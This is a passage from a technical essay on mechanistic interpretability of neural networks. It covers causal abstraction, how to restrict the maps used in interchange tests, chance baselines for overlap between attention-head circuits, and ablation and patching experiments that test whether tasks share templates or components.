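- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function and we intervene only with values that some input produces.

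The addition network shows roughly why. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated $\varphi$ can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from them and store 1 + 2 in one of its coordinates. If we replace this 3 with an 11, the inverse function only has to return some activations that make the network output 14. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Another $\varphi$ could do the same with $y+z$. In each case $\varphi$ computes the partial sum, whether or not the network does.

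In practice, researchers can sometimes learn such maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items either both match or both differ. They then tested an algorithm that first compares the items in each pair. With rotations, this algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the first two, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With a complicated nonlinear map, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The most complicated map achieved over 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

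They found the same problem in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order in both clauses. Learnable maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models could not do the task and so were not covered by the theorem. Rotations fitted the 410-million-parameter model nearly perfectly only once it was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's during training. But their accuracy was at times higher than the model's, so even a rotation may partly learn the task itself.

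In the experiments, an algorithm that copied the first item in the matching task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map, apparently because the nonlinear maps were not powerful enough. On the task about names, a map trained on one set of names worked poorly on names outside that set. A perfect map may therefore exist in theory even if researchers cannot train one that generalizes.

A test restricted to linear maps may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but an unrestricted test can find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise a compromise between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

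### What could justify a restriction on maps

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem about physical systems. If a system implements a computation whenever some mapping exists between their states, systems that seem to compute nothing could count as implementing almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this argument to neural networks and define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A claim to have found an algorithm is therefore incomplete until we know which maps the researcher allowed.

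They accept that, under any map, a system implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives us a way to control the system's output. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. Besides explaining the behaviour we have observed, we usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a map helps with this only if it picks out representations that the system itself uses.

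For example, suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A map that only assigns suitable values to the familiar shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Similarly, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models and could then predict how the models would handle variants of a task.

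This gives a better reason for restricting maps than a general preference for linear ones. A linear restriction is somewhat plausible, because later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also discuss small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to encode a symbol and its length to encode the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to linear maps could miss the template in those networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks, but we can check whether a particular map predicts new cases.

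Keeping maps linear is not enough in any case. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a linear map can connect two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network. Suppose that in two-digit addition, a direction $d$ has the value +1 if the ones digits carry and −1 if they don't, but the network never uses it. Another direction, $s$, is normally 0. Setting it to +1 would add ten to the answer, and setting it to −1 would subtract ten. A rotation by 45° defines two new coordinates:

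$$u = \frac{d+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{d-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If we take a problem without a carry, where $d=-1$ and $s=0$, and give $u$ its value from a problem with a carry, $u$ becomes $1/\sqrt{2}$ while $v$ stays at $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Rotating back gives $d=0$ and $s=1$, so the answer rises by ten. If both problems have a carry, $u$ doesn't change and neither does the answer. The coordinate $u$ therefore passes every interchange test for a carry variable, though the network never uses $d$ to set $s$.

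Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations alone had failed to locate a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates succeeded. When they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Since networks can compensate for ablations, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not rely on the supposed carry variable.

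They also found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia 1B uses a singular or plural verb. English has no such rule, so we have little reason to think the model learned one. So although a faithful template must pass the interchange test with a limited map, researchers also need evidence that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes.

### Why a measure of unification cannot choose

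One might hope to choose between rival explanations by measuring how well each unifies the evidence. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define co-explanation, their comparison of joint and separate probabilities, as

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

If $E$ gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5 and both together a probability of 0.4, its co-explanation is $\log_2(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.68$ bits.

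A template and a shared component can both receive this score on the same observations. Suppose a language model learns to copy both repeated names and repeated numbers. One explanation is that it has two sets of heads with the same design, and that training conditions which produce one set usually produce the other. Another is that a single set of heads does both tasks. Under either explanation, one could reasonably assign a probability of 0.5 to the model learning each task and 0.4 to its learning both. Both explanations would score 0.68 bits, because the formula depends only on the probabilities and not on how $E$ describes the parts. The two explanations would imply different probabilities for a further observation, such as whether the model can still copy numbers after the heads that copy names are ablated.

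Co-explanation also does not measure an explanation's overall quality. In the example, the logarithm of the joint probability is −1.32, which is the sum of −2 for the observations taken separately and 0.68 for co-explanation. An explanation that made both observations certain would have a better total, 0, but no co-explanation, because the connection between the observations could not make them any more probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat co-explanation as one virtue among several.

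### Making a template stringent enough to test

A template needs to be stringent in Kitcher's sense, meaning that it restricts what may count as an instance. Causal abstraction makes it clearer which restrictions matter. The template should have fixed roles, and at least one should be an intermediate step that doesn't already determine the answer. The model with $x+y$ meets this requirement, but the model containing only the full sum of three numbers does not. A researcher can also make the roles harder to fill by testing several variables at once, since a single map must then be correct for all of them.

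A template should also fix the order of its roles, because one that allows any order has fewer ways to fail. For example, if a network adds $x$ and $y$ before it adds $z$, the partial sum should appear in layers after those that hold only the separate numbers and before those that hold only the total.

Researchers should choose the class of maps before seeing the results, then train the map on some inputs and test it on others, such as new names. They should also run the same search with algorithms they believe are wrong and on networks with random weights. If these controls score as well as the proposed template does on the trained network, the score mostly reflects the flexibility of the map. An ablation can then help establish whether the network depends on the variable during normal operation.

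A template should also make predictions about networks that nobody has examined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "fruitfulness" for the probability that an explanation gives to data that researchers didn't have when they devised it. For three-number addition, a researcher might predict that rotations will locate $x+y$ in the middle layers of a new network with at least 90% accuracy, and that $y+z$ will do clearly worse. If the prediction fails, the researcher can loosen the template, as happened when the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem became an approximate one. But the network that prompted the change can't count as independent support for the looser version, which needs to be tested on other networks.

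## Experiments that separate a shared template from shared components

The language model that copies both repeated names and repeated numbers might have two sets of heads with the same design, or one set that does both tasks. These hypotheses can have the same co-explanation score, but they predict different results when a researcher intervenes on the heads. Researchers also need to test whether the tasks use the same heads in different procedures, or share neither heads nor a procedure.

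### What each case predicts

| What the tasks share | Overlap of components | Ablating one task's components | Patching activity from one task into the other | Roles and their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and components | Well above chance | Harms both tasks | Changes the answer as the template predicts | Same roles and order, in the same components |
| Template only | Near chance | Harms only that task | Usually has little effect | Same roles and order, in different components |
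| Components only | Well above chance | Harms both tasks | May disrupt the other task, but not as a common template predicts | Different roles or order |
| Neither | Near chance | Harms only that task | Usually has little effect | Different roles or order |

Overlap measurements and ablations mainly test for shared components. To test whether the tasks also share a template, a researcher has to intervene on the intermediate steps of each task, for instance with interchange interventions, and check whether the same roles occur in the same order.

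Real cases are often mixed, as with names and colours in GPT-2 Medium, so it is best to apply the predictions to each role separately.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. Suppose a researcher selects the top 10%, or 38 heads, for each of two tasks. If both selections were random, each head in the first set would have a probability of 38/384 of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared heads would be

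$$\frac{38 \times 38}{384} \approx 3.8.$$

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly $x$ heads:

$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{38}{x}\binom{346}{38-x}}{\binom{384}{38}}.$$

The number of heads shared by two random sets has a standard deviation of about 1.75 here, so 11 shared heads would be four standard deviations above the average and look significant. But suppose both tasks rely on the eight middle layers, which contain 128 heads. Two random sets of 38 from those layers share $38^2/128 \approx 11.3$ heads on average. An overlap of 11 would then show only that both tasks use these layers.

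A layer-matched baseline corrects for this. The researcher keeps the number of heads that each task has in each layer and shuffles which heads they are. If the tasks have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{16}.$$

Two tasks that each use 10 of the 16 heads in one layer must share at least four, and would share about 6.3 on average by chance. Pandey used both baselines for the heads that respond to false claims, and the overlap remained significant in all eight models with a layer-matched test. The overlap between names and colours also seems too large to be due to chance. Their circuits have 29 and 28 heads and share 25. By chance they would share about 2.1 if drawn from all 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium, or 6.3 if both were drawn from the same 128.

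The baseline also depends on which heads are eligible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares the 16 most important heads for different examples of a copying task in Pythia-410M. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set. For two random sets of $K$ heads out of $N$, the index is about $K/(2N-K)$, or 0.021 when all 384 heads are eligible. The paper excluded attention sinks, which raised its baselines to between 0.031 and 0.073. The observed overlaps were still much higher for most models.

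Ties in head scores can also inflate overlap. If many heads have the same score and a program always picks the first ones on its list, two tasks will appear to share heads that score no higher than the rest for either task. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found high overlap between sets of heads that fell sharply when tied heads were chosen at random.

Features can also overlap by chance. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 16/64, or 0.25, on a scale where 1 means they coincide. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore generates 200 pairs of random subspaces of the relevant sizes and counts an overlap as significant only if it exceeds 99% of the overlaps between these pairs.

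Even a highly significant overlap may have an uninteresting cause. For two random sets of ten heads, *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gives the 95th percentile of the Jaccard index as about 0.05, which is one shared head out of 19 distinct heads. The overlaps it found between language models and their instruction-tuned versions had probabilities of at most $7 \times 10^{-15}$ under this baseline. Chance therefore cannot explain them, but tuning starts from the original model's weights, so we should expect many of the same heads to remain important.

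*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the overlap between tasks in the same cognitive domain with the overlap between tasks in different domains. This comparison can help separate components that related tasks share from those that every task needs, which raise both overlaps and so contribute little to the difference. The paper then reassigns the domain labels at random 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

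### Ablating one task's circuit and testing the other

The clearest sign that two tasks depend on different components is a double dissociation, in which ablating each task's circuit impairs performance on that task but not on the other.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the correct answer was the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or a token from a fixed table that the model had memorized. Ablating all the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but preserved the memorized answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired the memorized answers but preserved copying. Six of the seven models that had learned both rules showed this pattern.

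Copying and looking up an answer require different steps, so these tasks share neither a template nor the components that matter most. But we know that their templates differ because of how the tasks work, not because of the double dissociation, which would look the same if a model had two copying mechanisms with the same design.

If only one of the two ablations is selective, there are other explanations. The second task may be easier, or the model may already do so badly on it that accuracy can hardly fall. The model may also have backup heads that take over in the second task, a behavior McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Backup heads can make two tasks appear to use separate components even if they normally share them. Researchers can test for this by ablating the backups too, or by patching in misleading activity instead of removing the head's output.

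If an ablation harms both tasks, the next step is to compare it with suitable controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines five heads that matter for a copying task. On new examples, ablating one of them had an average effect of 0.412 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability. The averages were 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But ablating the chosen heads affected copying only 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, which is within the middle 90% of results for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). The heads clearly matter for copying, but this small difference is weak evidence that they matter specifically for copying.

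Li and Subramani divided the components of each pair of circuits into those that both tasks used and those that only one used. Ablating the shared components generally did the most damage. Ablating the components found in only one circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own, so a component can be exclusive to a circuit without being specific to that circuit's task. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

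Two sets of heads can also overlap heavily even though the shared heads don't explain the behaviour by themselves. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with a language impairment, such as Broca's aphasia. For the same impairment, the sets found on a task about Cinderella and a task about a sandwich generally overlapped more than expected by chance. But in all seven pairs with shared heads, removing only those heads failed to produce the impairment on either task. Removing only the heads found in one set also failed, so the impairment seems to depend on the combination of shared and unshared heads. The overlap is also less impressive because 55 of the 76 shared heads had tied scores on both tasks.

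### Patching one task's activity into the other

Patching can test whether a shared component does the same thing in both tasks if the patch changes an intermediate step. Suppose one text contains "Mary Smith" and another contains "7 4". In the second text, a previous-token head writes to the position of 4 the information that 7 came before it. We can copy this information to the position of "Smith" in the first text and then end that text with 7. If one pair of heads handles both names and numbers, the later head should attend to "Smith" and raise its logit. If the model has separate heads for numbers, the later one may attend to "Smith" but fail to copy it because it is a name.

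Copying the later head's output would be a much weaker test, because that output already promotes 4. Inserting it into the first text would make 4 more likely whether or not the model handles names in the same way. The high-level model of addition whose only variable was the final sum had the same problem.

A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the same head might serve both tasks but write labels for names and numbers in different directions. The tasks would then share a head but use different features. A patch might also succeed without any shared heads if two separate sets of heads happen to use compatible labels. The researcher therefore needs to know which heads act on the label after the patch.

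In the repair experiment on GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads, Merullo and colleagues also tested an intermediate step, but they forced the heads' attention instead of patching in activity from the other task.

### Carrying a fixed set of heads to new conditions

If researchers search for important heads separately in each condition, they may find a different set each time, so their success shows that the search method works in those conditions but not that the model reuses its components. A stricter test is to choose the heads in one condition and test the same set in the others.

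In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M artificial prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. Increasing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference between two words, "various" and "successful", although neither was a correct answer. They then looked for a set of at most 12 attention heads that explained this shift. Ablating the set should remove the shift, and patching in its average activity from prompts with the other number of Bs should reproduce it.

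Ablating the set chosen for each of four ways of ordering the symbols removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift. With different numbers of Bs and Cs, ablating the same sets removed 61% to 84% on average. The sets still worked when the wording of the final cue changed.

The sets transferred less reliably between orderings. In a comparison with eight heads per set, the patching score ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means patching reproduces the whole shift and a negative score means the result is worse than without patching. Transfer between answer words also varied. The sets chosen for "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the shift for "yes" and "no", almost as much as newly chosen sets (81%). For "cat" and "dog", they removed only 38%, compared with 64% for new sets.

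The main test used ordinary language. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Without intervention, it was right 77% of the time. Li and colleagues ablated eight heads that they had chosen using only artificial prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers:

| Heads ablated | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
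|---|---|
| Eight chosen on the reports | 15.2 |
| Eight chosen on artificial prompts | 8.2 |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

In a larger set of tests, heads chosen on artificial prompts lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in GPT-2, 7.4 in Pythia-410M and 8.6 in Pythia-1B. This is good evidence that the two tasks share some components, because the choice of heads didn't depend on the reports.

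The role of the shared heads is less clear. They might weigh evidence, but because both tasks require the model to choose between "yes" and "no", they might merely help to produce one of those words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't distinguish these explanations. The weaker transfer to "cat" and "dog" suggests that part of the effect depends on the answer words. A researcher could investigate further by ablating the same heads in two more tasks, one in which the model names the state ("open" or "closed") and a yes-or-no task with no reports to count. If the heads weigh evidence, ablation should impair only the first task.

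In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested reuse in a different way, by giving 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. The typical model answered 87.4% correctly in digits, but only 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They also selected the most important 1% of MLP neurons for each format. The average Jaccard overlap with the neurons for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, all well above the overlap of about 0.005 expected between two random sets of this size.

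When a sum in words barely engaged the neurons for sums in digits, the models almost always got it wrong. This is evidence against the models having a second, equally good set of neurons for sums in words, since they could then succeed without the first. But engaging the neurons did not guarantee a correct answer, and de Varda and colleagues say they can't infer what the neurons compute. The overlap therefore supports shared components but doesn't identify a template.

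### Matching components between two networks

Researchers who compare two networks have to match their components before they can test whether the matched components have the same function. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* does this with independently trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each autoencoder compresses its input into two blocks of two numbers. The paper fits a conversion between every block in one network and every block in the other, and chooses the pairing with the lowest error on new examples. It then translates a change to a block in one network into a change to the matching block in the other, and tests whether the two changes have the same effect on the networks' reconstructions.

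These networks have only two possible pairings, but a researcher who searches 384 heads for the best match to a given head will probably find one that looks good by chance. Researchers therefore need to match the heads on some data and test them on other data. For example, they could match previous-token heads by their attention on random sequences, then change the labels these heads write in ordinary sentences and see whether later heads respond in the same way. The second-best match, or a random head from the same layer, can serve as a control.

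Failing to find a good match between heads in two networks is evidence against shared components but not against a shared template. The second network may split one role among several heads, or fill it with a head that otherwise has little in common with the first network's. Researchers can test for the template by finding whatever fills the role in each network and intervening on it, without matching individual heads.

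### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

All of these comparisons assume that searching for a circuit gives much the same result each time. The main experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows that this can be far from true. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a task that an induction mechanism can solve. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, so the correct continuation was the target word.

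The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed words from all four. For each condition, they drew three sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, tests the connections between components and deletes those that hardly affect the model's predictions.

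| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the strict core | Benefit to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 66.9% | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53.3% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 44.7% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 13.7% | 97.0% |

The overlaps are Jaccard indices for connections. The strict core consists of the connections found in all five conditions. For the last column, the researchers added to this core the connections found in only one condition, then divided the average gain on the other conditions by the gain on that condition.

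The structural differences between the circuits do not establish that the models, even the larger ones, use different mechanisms for common and rare words. Overlap was slightly but reliably lower between bands than within them, and the strict core kept less of the circuits' accuracy as the models grew. But the connections found in only one condition helped the other conditions almost as much as their own. These connections were also unstable, since 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of the three extractions for their condition.

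A looser core contains the connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The two cores can differ this much if some connections are useful but replaceable, so that each search keeps only some of them. If each search independently has an 80% chance of keeping such a connection, all five will keep it with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, but at least three will keep it with probability 0.94. A strict core can therefore omit most of a mechanism even when each search finds most of it.

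In Pythia-1.4B, the connections in the strict core kept only 13.7% of the circuits' accuracy, but the core contained all 25 heads with the characteristic attention pattern of induction heads. Previous-token heads were also over-represented in the core. The circuits are therefore much more similar in their important heads than in their connections.

The choice of unit also affects how complete a circuit seems. The strict core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose from about 12% to about 97% when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of its components. Many studies, including the comparison of names and colours, count whole components in this way. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks use the same heads, but it can't show that the heads communicate in the same way.

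Dividing a circuit into stages before comparing it with another can also help. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares how vision-language models perform tasks such as counting in text and in images. It separates the parts of each circuit that process the data, the question and the answer, and examines structural and functional overlap separately. Without the division into stages, two circuits that process the data differently but produce the answer in the same way might look half shared.

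Bayat Makou and colleagues applied their method to the six small transformers with two rules to check that it could detect a real difference. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In a second experiment on the Pythia models, with 75 circuits for choosing between "is" and "are", connections specific to one frequency band again helped on the other bands almost as much as on their own (94% to 99%).

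The researchers also exchanged the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they made the exchange at the layer where it worked best, which was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). The stream may already have contained the answer by then, so the exchange could have succeeded even if the earlier steps had differed.

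The main evidence for one mechanism is the transfer of circuits between bands and the heads in the core. This evidence is strong, but it has limits. The method keeps or deletes a connection at all token positions together, so it could miss a difference in the positions where the models use it. The experiment also cannot rule out that a model contains several redundant routes, each able to copy the word. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard unstable extraction and many equally good circuits as established causes of the variation, and redundant routes as a possible cause.

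As instances of a template, the 75 circuits provide at most five confirmations that networks develop induction mechanisms, one for each model, and all five models have similar architectures and the same training data. Extracting more circuits from these models would add no independent evidence, much as copies of one ancestral gene circuit add little evidence of repeated evolution.

The experiment also shows that overlap needs an upper baseline as well as a lower one. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same task and band had an average overlap of 0.385. A circuit for a different task that overlapped with them by 0.37 would be almost as similar to them as they are to each other. Researchers should therefore repeat the extraction for each task before treating a low overlap between tasks as evidence of different components.

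### What would count against each claim

The claim that two tasks share components is doubtful if their overlap is no higher than a layer-matched baseline while repeated extractions for each task agree closely. A double dissociation that persists after the researcher ablates likely backups is stronger evidence against the claim. Two tasks can also share heads without sharing features.

A template leaves open which components fill its roles, so low overlap does not refute a shared template. Evidence against one comes from intervening on a role and not seeing the effect the template predicts. If researchers change the label on B's position from A to C and the model still promotes B after A, either the label isn't the intermediate step or another route can replace it. If the result persists after they block the plausible alternative routes, it is good evidence that this task does not follow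 the induction template. Steps in the wrong order would also count against the template, for example if the later heads found the right position before the label existed. Failing to find a role is weaker evidence, since the search may have used the wrong unit or too restrictive a map.

Two tasks can use many of the same components without sharing a template, because they may need the same infrastructure or produce answers in the same format. Patching an intermediate step in one task would refute the claim that they share only components if it changed the other task in the way expected from a shared template.

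The claim that two tasks share neither a template nor components is the hardest to test, because a loose enough template will fit almost any two tasks. Researchers can reject only a template they have specified, using components at a stated level. For instance, copying and table lookup in the small transformers don't share the induction template, but both fit a template that requires only a cue followed by an answer.
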